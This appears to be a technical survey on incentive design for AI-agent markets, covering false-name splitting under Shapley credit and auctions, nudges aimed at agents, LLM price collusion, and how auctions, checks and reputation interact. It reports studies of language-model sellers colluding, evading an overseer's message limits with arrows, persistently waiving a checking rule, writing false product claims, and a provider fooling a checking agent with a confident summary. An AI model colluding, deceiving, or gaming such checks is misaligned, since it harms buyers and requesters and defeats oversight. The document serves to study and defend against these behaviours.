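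Burnat and Davidson (2026) use this example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* to prove that no rule can pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also prevent owners from gaining by splitting. Leave-one-out credit is even easier to exploit, because each necessary part receives the full 12 dollars.

Interchangeable copies can instead reduce their owner's share. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) gives an example that matches the earlier repair with one writer and two searchers. An owner who controls both searchers receives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 of the value, but would receive 1/2 by entering only one.

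But when agents have diminishing returns, meaning that each adds less to a larger group, adding a redundant copy never lowers its owner's total Shapley value, as Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. Two copies make it more likely that one joins early. This helps the owner if early arrivals contribute most, as when rival searchers look for the same fault, but hurts if an agent contributes only after a partner has joined, as when a searcher's team also needs a writer.

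| Job worth 12 dollars | Owner's pay with one agent | Owner's pay with two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writer and checker both necessary; owner splits the writer into two necessary parts | 6 | 8 |
| Writer and searcher both necessary; owner copies the searcher | 6 | 4 |
| Either of two rival searchers is enough; owner copies its searcher | 6 | 8 |

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, bound these effects for teams that succeed when their members' combined weight reaches a quota. With $n$ players, splitting one into two can multiply its owner's Shapley share by at most $2n/(n+1)$ or divide it by at most $(n+1)/2$. The changes in the table are the largest possible for two players.

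The Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's contribution over every group it could join, removes the gain from splitting one agent into two. The writer's owner would still receive 6 dollars after the split, 3 for each part. But the checker's pay would fall from 6 dollars to 3, leaving 3 of the 12 dollars unpaid. If the requester scaled up the payments to distribute the full 12 dollars, each of the three agents would get 4 and the owner would again have 8.

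A fee for each extra name can also discourage splitting. In the writer and checker example, the writer's second name adds 2 dollars to its owner's pay, a third adds 1 dollar and a fourth adds 60 cents, so a fee above 2 dollars for each extra name would make splitting unprofitable.

Burnat and Davidson instead group similar contributions and calculate credit for each group. They tested this on payments to simulated providers of training data. When a provider duplicated its data under several names, the plain Shapley value paid it 1.74 times what it would have received honestly, and grouping reduced this to 0.96 times. Grouping did not help when a provider divided its data into three separate parts, because nothing in the data linked them. The provider received 1.61 times its honest amount with grouping and 1.60 times without. A looser test of similarity raised this to 1.84 times, because it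 merged data from unrelated providers. An owner that splits one agent into a searcher and a writer would be similarly hard to catch without evidence of who owns them.

### False names in auctions

In a second-price auction for a single task, a provider cannot gain by bidding under a second name, because the extra bid can only lower the price the requester pays. Providers can gain from using several names when a job has several necessary parts.

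In the earlier VCG example, a searcher and a repairer with costs of 1 and 2 dollars received 7 dollars between them, although their only rival would have done the whole job for 5. A provider that owns both agents therefore earns more by entering them separately than as a single bidder.

| How the provider enters | Payment | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent bidding 3 | 5 | 2 |
| A searcher bidding 1 and a repairer bidding 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 |
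| A searcher and a repairer both bidding 0 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 7 |

Economists and computer scientists studied false-name bidding long before language models. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that in auctions for several items, a bidder cannot profit from using false names under VCG if the other bidders' combined valuation has diminishing returns. False names can still be profitable when each bidder's own valuation has this property, so a seller cannot rule out the attack by checking bidders one at a time.

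An entry fee does not solve the problem in this example. It would have to exceed 5 dollars per name to make the second name unprofitable, but an honest provider earns only 2 dollars and would stay away. A refundable deposit does not help either, since both agents do the work they promised.

Deposits are more useful against agents that do bad work or back out. In the agent market proposed in *SYLVA* (2026), an agent loses part of its deposit for faulty work, and the system deactivates the agent when too little of the deposit remains. Its owner must pay another deposit to return under a new name. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a bidder that waits for the result and then withdraws some of the bids it made under false names. A requester could discourage this by keeping the deposit of anyone who withdraws.

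The most direct remedy is to find out who owns each agent. If the requester knows that the searcher and repairer have the same owner, it can treat them as a single bidder and pay 5 dollars. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity. This makes extra names more expensive, although an owner could still register several companies.

Open markets without such checks often rely on ratings, which an owner can fake by having its accounts hire and praise one another. *AgentValve* limits how much a buyer's agent may pay, and an attacker cannot raise that limit just by adding accounts. It must gain more capacity on the links from the rest of the market to its accounts. Looking for similar accounts may not be enough, because language models can easily vary their wording. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which a single model posts fraudulent listings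 under several names and words each one differently.

### Listings written for machine readers

A provider with only one account can still try to influence how a model reads its offer. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) define a mecha-nudge as a change in presentation that influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. A mecha-nudge leaves all the options open, unlike a prompt injection, which plants instructions for the model. It can also be unintentional, since a seller might create one by copying a successful listing.

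They looked for mecha-nudges in about six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini select or pass over each listing in large samples from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each period, they then trained one small model to predict these decisions from the listing's text and another to predict them without it. The first model's advantage over the second measures, in bits, how much usable information the text contains about the decision. They balanced the samples so that half of the decisions were selections, which makes the maximum 1 bit.

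The average rose by 0.143 bits, from 0.645 before ChatGPT's release to 0.788 afterwards. That is about 40% of the largest possible increase, 0.355 bits. This means the probability the predictor typically gave to the actual decision rose from about 78% to 86%.

This measures how predictable the decision is, and a decision can become more predictable because the listing is easier to reject. For example, the word "junk" made rejections easier to predict. The result therefore does not show that sellers persuaded agents to choose their products more often.

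Several checks rule out simpler explanations. When GPT-5-mini reworded old listings without changing the facts, the measure rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI-assisted writing alone does not explain the increase. Drug labels, which follow fixed templates, showed no clear change. Accounting for price, reviews and discounts reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. In a separate study with people, newer listings contained 0.015 fewer bits about the participants' own choices, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.044 to 0.014) includes zero.

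The timing fits less well with the idea that sellers were trying to influence agents. The measure jumped in the first half of 2023, fell over the following year and rose again after ChatGPT gained the ability to search live listings in October 2024. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers lost interest when their early efforts brought no reward. But the first jump came before ChatGPT could read new listings, so something else may have caused it. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that their data cannot establish a cause.

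Experiments provide more direct evidence that presentation affects agents. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) reports that nudges changed models' choices more than people's, even after standard remedies were applied. More reasoning does not reliably help. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents set to reason more were less likely to follow a default option but more easily swayed by social influence. A provider in the software repair might therefore gain by describing its agent as the one most teams choose. The requester could avoid this by showing the model that selects agents only providers' prices and test results, not their descriptions.

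## Collusion among agents

Checking who owns each agent stops one owner from posing as several bidders, but separate owners can still collude. In the second-price auction for the software repair, providers A, B and C have costs of 2, 3 and 5 dollars. Suppose A and B agree that B will bid above its cost, while C bids its true cost.

| B's bid | Requester pays A | A's profit | B's profit | Joint profit |
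|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 (honest) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 or more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The proof that honest bidding is optimal still holds, because neither provider can earn more from the auction by changing its own bid alone. But B loses whether it bids 3 or 5, so a false bid costs it nothing, and it will join the ring for any share of A's extra 2 dollars.

The second-price rule also makes breaking the agreement unprofitable for B. B can win the job only by bidding below 2 dollars, and it would then receive 2 dollars for work that costs it 3. If the requester instead paid the winner its own bid, A would have to bid nearly 5 dollars to profit from the ring, and B could undercut it at 4.90 and earn 1.90.

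The falling-price auction recommended earlier has the same weakness, because B can drop out as soon as the auction opens. A price cap of 4 dollars would limit the requester's loss to 1 dollar, but the requester would get no repair when C was the only provider available. Judges in peer prediction can collude similarly by agreeing on their answers before reading the work.

### Agreements and parallel prices

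Sellers can keep prices high by explicit agreement. They can also do so without communicating, if each learns that a price cut today leads to low prices tomorrow. Competition law in many countries forbids such agreements but generally allows the parallel pricing, as Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. One reason is that courts would find it very hard to devise an enforceable remedy against firms that only respond to each other's prices.

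Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a condition for this silent kind of collusion between two sellers. Each seller earns $\pi_C$ per round while both keep prices high and $\pi_N$ when they compete. A seller that undercuts its rival earns $\pi_D$ once. The rival notices with probability $\rho$, and both then compete for ever. Let $\delta$ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Undercutting does not pay if

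$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_C+\rho\,(\pi_C-\pi_N)}.$$

Suppose the three profits are 5, 3 and 6 dollars. A seller that undercuts its rival gains 1 dollar now but risks losing 2 dollars in every later round. If the rival always notices, any seller with $\delta$ of at least 1/3 will keep its price high. If the rival notices only 10% of the time, $\delta$ must be at least 0.83. Collusion should therefore weaken when a seller is impatient or cannot see its rival's prices.

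### Sellers that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had ten language models, five sellers and five buyers, trade metal for 30 rounds. Each agent could trade one lot per round. A lot cost each seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 dollars to each buyer. In most tests the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and could send each other one message per round.

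| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages allowed | 90.52 | 451 |
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

Sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices, and their private reasoning showed more signs of coordination. But they earned less, though the difference is uncertain. The averages imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so buyers often refused the higher prices.

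Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 dollars as the competitive price and any higher price as a sign of collusion. This benchmark is weak because, with five buyers and five sellers who each want to trade one lot, supply equals demand at every price from 80 to 100 dollars, and 90 is only the midpoint. Comparisons between conditions are more informative than the distance from 90 dollars.

The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages. The sellers knew about it and that they could lose their trading licences. The overseer lowered prices by about 4 dollars, but it made almost no difference once the chief executive sent a note threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins. In the same note, the chief executive announced a score based on the average price of each seller's trades. The score alone gives a seller a reason to hold out for a high price, so the prices of 96 dollars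 may not reflect collusion at all.

The choice of model had a smaller effect. Average prices were $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Differences between sellers

Keppo and colleagues studied sellers that could not talk to each other but usually saw each other's past prices. Most ran on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The prompts told patient sellers to value the future highly ($\delta=0.95$) and impatient ones to consider only the current round. With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 dollars and the price that maximised joint profit was 1.92 dollars. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

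| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and adapting Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% |

A Q-learner is a simple program that learns by trial and error which price earns the most after each pair of previous prices. It did not respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady, and the two never settled on a common price. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. When only one seller could see its rival's prices, that seller undercut the other. This fits the formula, since the rival could not detect a price cut.

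Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five sellers, but they calculate all three percentages from the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 dollars for the larger markets, so the prices were actually 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. The three sellers charged 2.00 dollars, the price that maximises their joint profit. Five sellers colluded much less successfully but still charged more than the competitive price.

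A check with GPT-5-mini is harder to interpret. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 dollars, well above the 1.92 dollars a perfect cartel would choose. At 2.31 dollars each would earn only about 7% more than under competition, compared with 51% more at the cartel price. The price fell to 2.00 dollars when the sellers differed in patience and to 2.09 dollars when they differed in data, both still above the cartel price. The high prices may reflect poor price-setting rather than skilled collusion.

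### Who chooses the strategy

In these experiments, the researchers chose each seller's instructions, whereas companies choose their own. Carissimo and colleagues argue that companies acting independently would not choose algorithms that collude. The team simulated two Q-learners, each with a designer who set how fast it learned, how often it tried a random price and how much weight it gave future rewards. Each setting had ten possible values, which made a million possible pairs, and each pair played 40,000 rounds.

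When each designer's settings were the best reply to the other's, prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. The most profitable pairs of settings were unequal, and the designers would not have chosen them independently. Carissimo and colleagues call such joint design "orchestration" and would treat it as explicit collusion. They note that online platforms increasingly supply pricing algorithms to their own sellers, so a single company could orchestrate their pricing.

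Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, reached a less reassuring result in a model where each company chooses an already trained program and how quickly it adapts to a new rival. Q-learners with equal costs earned profits about 50% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in one equilibrium and 70% in another. This took 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

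Training probably explains much of the disagreement. The programs in Carissimo and colleagues' study started with no experience, and their early mistakes counted against them. The programs in Luo and colleagues' study trained without penalty beside a partner with identical settings, so some of the coordination may have happened before the companies made any choice. Collusion also largely disappeared when one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, because the lower-cost seller did better by competing. An earlier study found high collusion with even more unequal costs, but it gave both sellers the same algorithm.

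Luo and colleagues also ran a small test with GPT-5-mini, using 50 rounds and four possible prices. In both equilibria with a single strategy, the models started with a record of play against a partner that rewarded cooperation, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Without a record or strategic advice, GPT-5-mini usually priced competitively unless the game began at high prices. This differs from an earlier finding of collusion under a similar prompt, which Luo and colleagues could not replicate because the original models were no longer available.

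### Collusion after the reward stops

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what happens to collusion once it has formed. Two agents repeatedly check each other's analysis of a piece of code. They may accept an analysis only based on its complete log, but the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200. The rules therefore require them to reject everything. However, a verdict earns 10 points if it matches the true quality of the work, so accepting usually earns the points.

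Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed from it with one change at a time, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
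| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Past conversation deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| All memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent stopped the joint behaviour only while there was no reward. The newcomer never accepted, but the remaining agent still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when Cahyono replaced both agents. The figures for Gemini were 13 and 4 out of 15. Collusion always returned in DeepSeek pairs, even when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model family.

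"Collusion" may be too strong for what these agents did. They could not follow their rule and still do useful work, and accepting a good summary was a sensible way around it. In a smaller test, no GPT-6-Luna agent lied to an auditor to protect its partner, and colluding agents accepted work they knew might be wrong in only 2 of 27 cases. But the agents' shared habit of waiving a rule persisted, and such a habit would matter in the software repair if two checking agents got used to approving work without seeing the test logs.

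### Fragile prices and persistent habits

The findings on fragility and persistence are compatible, because collusion could be hard to start between dissimilar agents and still be hard to stop once it has begun. Keppo and colleagues put dissimilar sellers together from the start and measured whether high prices emerged, whereas Cahyono waited until a pair had colluded and then removed the reason for it.

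The incentives also differ. A seller that undercuts a high price gains immediately, so colluding sellers always have a reason to defect. In the checking game, an agent gains nothing by rejecting sound work, and once the reward stops it gains nothing either way, so a habit can easily persist.

History clearly matters in the checking game, since deleting all memory ended collusion in every model. It seems to matter in markets as well. In Luo and colleagues, one GPT-5-mini strategy that started with a record of cooperation returned to high prices even after long periods of competition. The strength of these effects depends on the model, as the table shows, and also on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of analysing code, telling them that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

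The most direct test would be to let sellers form a price cartel and then replace one of them. Cahyono tried this in a pilot of five markets with GPT-6-Luna, but new sellers started with prices above the monopoly level. Replacing a seller ended the collusive price without restoring competition, so the pilot was inconclusive.

### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but evidence on whether this works conflicts. In the pricing game, Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion cut the price charged by two patient sellers from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above their cost of $1 and far below the competitive price of $1.47. A profit-seeking provider would therefore have little reason to use the instruction.

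Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found almost no benefit in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and total output determines prices. Two firms each made two products and could collude by each specialising in a different product. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the level expected from independent firms. They ran each condition 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs.

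| Rule | Average collusion rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

For pairs of GPT-5 Mini, the ban raised the average rating from 2.93 to 3.60. The choice of model therefore cannot explain why instructions worked in one study and failed in the other, but the task and the wording probably can. A seller can easily obey a ban on price collusion by charging less. In the Cournot market, however, each firm had a cost advantage in one product, and the ban required it to maximise its own profit without specialising.

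### Penalties, variety and limits on messages

Under the enforced rule, ordinary code monitored output and applied warnings, fines and suspensions. Let $\Delta\pi$ be the extra profit from collusion, $p$ the probability that it is detected and $S$ the expected loss from penalties once it is. Collusion is not profitable if $pS\ge\Delta\pi$. For example, if collusion adds 100 dollars of profit and is detected a quarter of the time, the expected penalty must be at least 400 dollars. Fines in the experiment ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars.

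The improvement was large and appeared in all six pairings, but the test favoured the rule because the code monitored concentration and specialisation, the same measures that determined the collusion rating. Firms may have learned to satisfy the monitor without offering buyers better prices. They also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to avoid further fines, so better information may explain some of the effect.

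The condition also helps explain why Cahyono's penalties had so little effect. A fine of 10 points cancelled the 10 points an agent earned for accepting sound work, so accepting still left the agent no worse off. A fine of 20 points would have tested deterrence better.

Using a variety of models does not seem to be enough to prevent collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of identical models. Differences in patience, costs, access to data and type of algorithm did weaken price collusion. A requester cannot set its providers' costs or patience, but it can keep past bids private, which would make silent collusion harder. Members of a ring could still show each other their bids.

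Agents can also get around limits on messages. When the overseer in Agrawal and colleagues' study detected strong collusion, it restricted every seller to five characters per message. Some sellers then sent arrows to suggest which way prices should move. Prices were lower under this regime, but the sellers also faced surveillance and the possible loss of their licences, so the effect of the limit alone is unknown.

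A limit on message length can also cause the collusion it is meant to prevent. The agents in Cahyono's game began waiving the rule because the evidence it required did not fit in their messages. When Cahyono lifted the limit and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion read the full logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty items. In the software repair, the requester should therefore restrict messages between competing bidders, but not the test logs that a checking agent needs.

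### From simulated markets to real ones

These experiments show that language models can sustain high prices under some conditions, but not how often deployed agents do so. The simulated markets have a few sellers, stable demand and no new competitors, and small changes to the prompt or starting prices can reverse the result. Keppo and colleagues note that pricing by language models is too recent to have produced much public data. Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms companies use.

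The closest field evidence concerns older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors used it. This fits the team's own finding that sellers who differ from one another struggle to collude. But petrol stations post public prices and face the same rivals every day. Providers bidding for software repairs may meet less often and never see each other's bids, which would make tacit collusion harder. An explicit ring like the one between A and B needs only a single agreement, and none of these experiments tested whether language-model agents would form one in a sealed procurement auction.

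## How the rules depend on one another

Each proof in the earlier sections holds the rest of the system fixed. The second-price auction is truthful if the bid does not affect any later decision, and a scoring rule is proper if the report cannot affect the outcome. A requester that combines these rules has to make sure that each one meets the conditions the others depend on.

### From bid to final payment

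A provider bases its bid on the chance that the requester will accept its repair, so the auction relies on the later check. Winning also gives the provider a profit to protect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* counts this profit as an outside interest that the payment for an honest report must outweigh.

The check depends on messages, because the checking agent can judge only the logs and files that reach it. The division of credit depends on the check, because a coalition's value is a judgement about whether its repair works. The same judgements make up the requester's record of past successes, which it may use to correct the next round of bids. One biased check can therefore distort the current payment, the division of credit and the next auction.

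### How the worse provider wins with an honest bid

Suppose providers A and B each spend $0.10 per attempt and owe $2 for a failed repair. A succeeds 80% of the time and B 70%. By the breakeven formula, A should bid $0.625 and B $1.00. The requester hires A and pays it B's bid for every repair that passes the check.

Now suppose B can get half its failures passed as successes, perhaps by writing a confident summary that the checking agent reads instead of running the tests. B's apparent success rate rises to 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, and its breakeven bid falls to (0.10 + 2 × 0.15)/0.85, or about $0.47. B now wins and receives A's bid of $0.625.

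The table covers 100 jobs. It assumes that each failed repair costs the requester $2, which the penalty is meant to cover.

| | Reliable check | B gets half its failures passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winner | A | B |
| Price per accepted repair | $1.00 | $0.625 |
| Repairs accepted | 80 | 85 |
| Repairs that work | 80 | 70 |
| Payments to the winner | $80 | $53 |
| Penalties received | $40 | $30 |
| Losses from failed repairs | $40 | $60 |
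| Requester's total cost | $80 | $83 |

B's bid of $0.47 is truthful, because that is its breakeven price under the check it faces. EA-RAM, the auction that allows for imperfect checks, would also choose B, because B could honestly report an 85% chance of acceptance. The requester's records would look good too, with a lower price and a higher acceptance rate than A offered.

B could win with less influence than this. It overtakes A once its apparent success rate exceeds 80%, which requires getting just over a third of its failures passed. If the check also passed half of A's failures, A's apparent rate would be 90% and A would win again. But at any given price, each provider would then gain only half as much from making its repairs more reliable, because half of the failures it prevented would have passed anyway.

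B earns about 13 cents per job under the lenient check, so it could offer the checking agent's owner up to that amount per job to keep the check lenient. The requester could pay the checking agent more for honesty, but *Beyond Self-Resolution* points out that raising the stakes outweighs an outside interest only if that interest stays the same size. If the requester raises contract prices in proportion, B's gain from winning also grows, and the balance between the payment for honesty and B's possible offer does not change.

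Adding a second check may not help either. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proves that the leakage of a combined label is at most the sum of its parts' leakage if the checks are independent, and gives an artificial example in which dependent checks exceed that limit. One check passes or fails repairs at random. The other gives the same result when B reports honestly and the opposite result when B does not. Each check alone passes half of the repairs whatever B does, so testing them separately reveals no influence. But B's report determines whether the two checks agree, so B would control a payment based on agreement.

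### Messages, copies and past forecasts

Charging for messages can discourage an agent from sending evidence needed for scoring. In the earlier evidence market, submitting a conclusive test log added only $0.11 to the checking agent's expected pay. If the requester charged more than $0.11 to send the log, the agent would expect to earn more by sending only its forecast. The requester could exempt such evidence from the charge, but it would then need another way to limit useless logs.

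Bidding also uses messages. Zhou and colleagues' Agora queries every eligible agent for its confidence in every step, so a job with ten steps and five eligible agents needs 50 queries before work starts.

Credit rules change the reward for entering copies of an agent, which also affects bids in the auction. An owner that can raise its Shapley share from 6 dollars to 8 by splitting its agent can bid up to 2 dollars less than an equally good rival for a place on the team. Under leave-one-out credit, a redundant copy reduces the original's credit to zero, so a provider could enter a copy of a rival's search agent to deprive the rival of its pay.

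Models base their bids on forecasts of their own success, and scoring past forecasts could make those forecasts more accurate. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed models their track records, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.184 to 0.169. Judging from the published success rates, a model that always forecast its own average success rate would have done slightly better, with an error of about 0.165. A proper scoring rule would reward a model for learning which tasks it will fail as well as its average success rate, but Fradkin and Krishnan gave the models only information, not rewards for accuracy.

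Corrections based on past results also need a reliable check. Agora updates its corrections only when it has reliable feedback, such as software tests, and otherwise uses fixed ones learned from public benchmarks. In the example above, feedback from the lenient check would lead the system to accept 85% as B's true success rate.

### Experiments with whole markets

In April 2026, researchers ran the whole sequence, from posting tasks to updating reputations, in a market of 25 agents, five from each of five low-cost models. Agents posted tasks, others bid, and the poster chose a contractor, who did the work and received half the agreed price. The poster then judged the result and decided how much of the other half to pay, and the market added the outcome to the agents' reputations. At intervals, it removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. The researchers ran each version ten times,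 usually for 24 rounds.

They measured the quality of the work, the agents' wealth, and surplus, which is the value of the work minus its computing cost. Surplus per completed task was 58% higher than when agents did their own tasks. But posters underpaid 14% of adequate work, and payment for mediocre work was only weakly correlated with its quality (0.16). Better allocation therefore raised the total value even though the scoring step worked badly. Posters that had paid more of what they owed tended to end up richer, but this correlation does not show that the market punished the others.

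Changing one rule often affected another part of the market. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, and the expected gains in quality and wealth did not appear. A requester that checks who owns each agent to prevent copies may therefore want to keep the name of each agent's model private. Replacing agents six times as fast lowered quality and wealth. Bargaining cost so much that a contract for a single task was unprofitable, so each contract covered ten tasks.

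Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied the link between scores and later sales. Their language-model merchants wrote product listings, and 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false even when the prompt told them to be honest. The platform saw only customers' complaints. It ignored complaints below the rate expected from mistakes, but any above that rate lowered a seller's reputation and therefore its sales. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% when every complaint counted.

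The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. False claims fell only when a merchant whose rating had dropped also received a note with instructions to reconsider its recent behaviour. With a lasting reminder, the share of false claims fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 to 34 points for the other two. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to self-interest, since a neutral note had no effect. But when a version of the note about reconsidering behaviour appeared every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty, so the note itself may explain part of the change.

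Other simulations connect several rules. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), agents bid for work and clients consider both price and reputation, so an agent can lose future jobs after a poor result. *BazaarBench* (2026) runs a second-hand market of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, saves its state, and continues from there with a different model controlling 20 of the agents. This is a good way to isolate the effect of one change, but each combination was continued only once, so chance could explain some of the differences.

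Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, design a network in which the results of each job affect whom agents trust and hire next. They tested its parts separately. They simulated the search for partners and the reputation system, and built a prototype for proving an agent's identity. Creating a proof took about 40 to 190 seconds, depending mainly on the amount of data, but checking one took less than a tenth of a second. The part that would write and revise the rules of cooperation has no test results yet.

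### Negotiating over shared protocols

Agents from different companies can communicate through shared protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. Neither protocol gives agents an incentive to negotiate honestly. In August 2026, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposed adding formal rules for bargaining and auctions, with a program that checks each message before delivering it. In a sealed auction, for example, the program would hide bids from rivals until bidding closed.

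In one set of tests, two agents had to divide 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods, so the best division gave each agent all of its preferred good. An even split achieved 75% of the best total value. The table shows the results of 30 trials per condition, with averages and standard deviations for the trials that ended in agreement.

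| Model | Negotiation | Agreements | Share of best value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 27 | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal offers | 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal offers, checked | 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 28 | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Formal offers | 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
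| Llama 4 Scout | Formal offers, checked | 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Formal offers helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades. The paper's main claim about the checking program is that it made both models' results more consistent, but the difference for Scout is too small to be convincing with 30 trials. The smaller model's gain in agreements is also doubtful, because two of its three apparent failures were agreements that the scoring software missed.

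In the auction test, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the bidder with the highest value won every time. That bidder always bid exactly 90 when run on Scout, but did so in only 1 of 30 trials when run on the smaller model, Llama 3.1. The paper concludes that a truthful mechanism does not guarantee truthful models. That is correct, but the errors in this test changed neither the winner nor the price, because Llama 3.1's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and any bid above 65 won at the same price. A bid of 75 would have lost, however, to a rival bidding 85.

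In the remaining task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. The researchers had planned to compare free and formal negotiation here too, but their software gave the agents the same instructions in every condition. None of these tests went on to have the work done and judged. The checking program also cannot detect misleading language inside a valid message, so it would not stop B's confident summary.

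### Which combinations have theorems or tests

| Rules combined | Theorem | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Task auction and imperfect check | Honest bidding is best if the provider takes the check as fixed | Recorded model answers, with no dishonest providers |
| Payment for a report, its influence on the label, and an interest in winning | Honesty is best if leakage is small enough | None |
| Payments for forecasts and evidence | Full disclosure is best if an outside event decides the outcome | None |
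| Shapley credit and split identities | No rule can pay exact Shapley values to every name and prevent gains from splitting | Simulated data providers |
| Complaints, reputation and later sales | None for language-model sellers | Simulation by Yang and colleagues |
| Posting, bidding, work, payment and reputation | None | Simulated market of 25 agents |
| Message charges and evidence needed for scoring | None | None |
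| Bids corrected by results that a bidder can influence | None | None |
| Collusion between bidders and checking agents | None | None |

Two theorems can be combined when one supplies what the other assumes. For example, the random inspections suggested earlier for scoring reports could also settle the repair contract, with the price and the penalty both multiplied by ten. B's summary would no longer affect its pay, so its breakeven bid would return to $1.00 and A would win. However, A would risk owing $20 on a job that cost it 10 cents, so a small provider might be unable to afford taking part.
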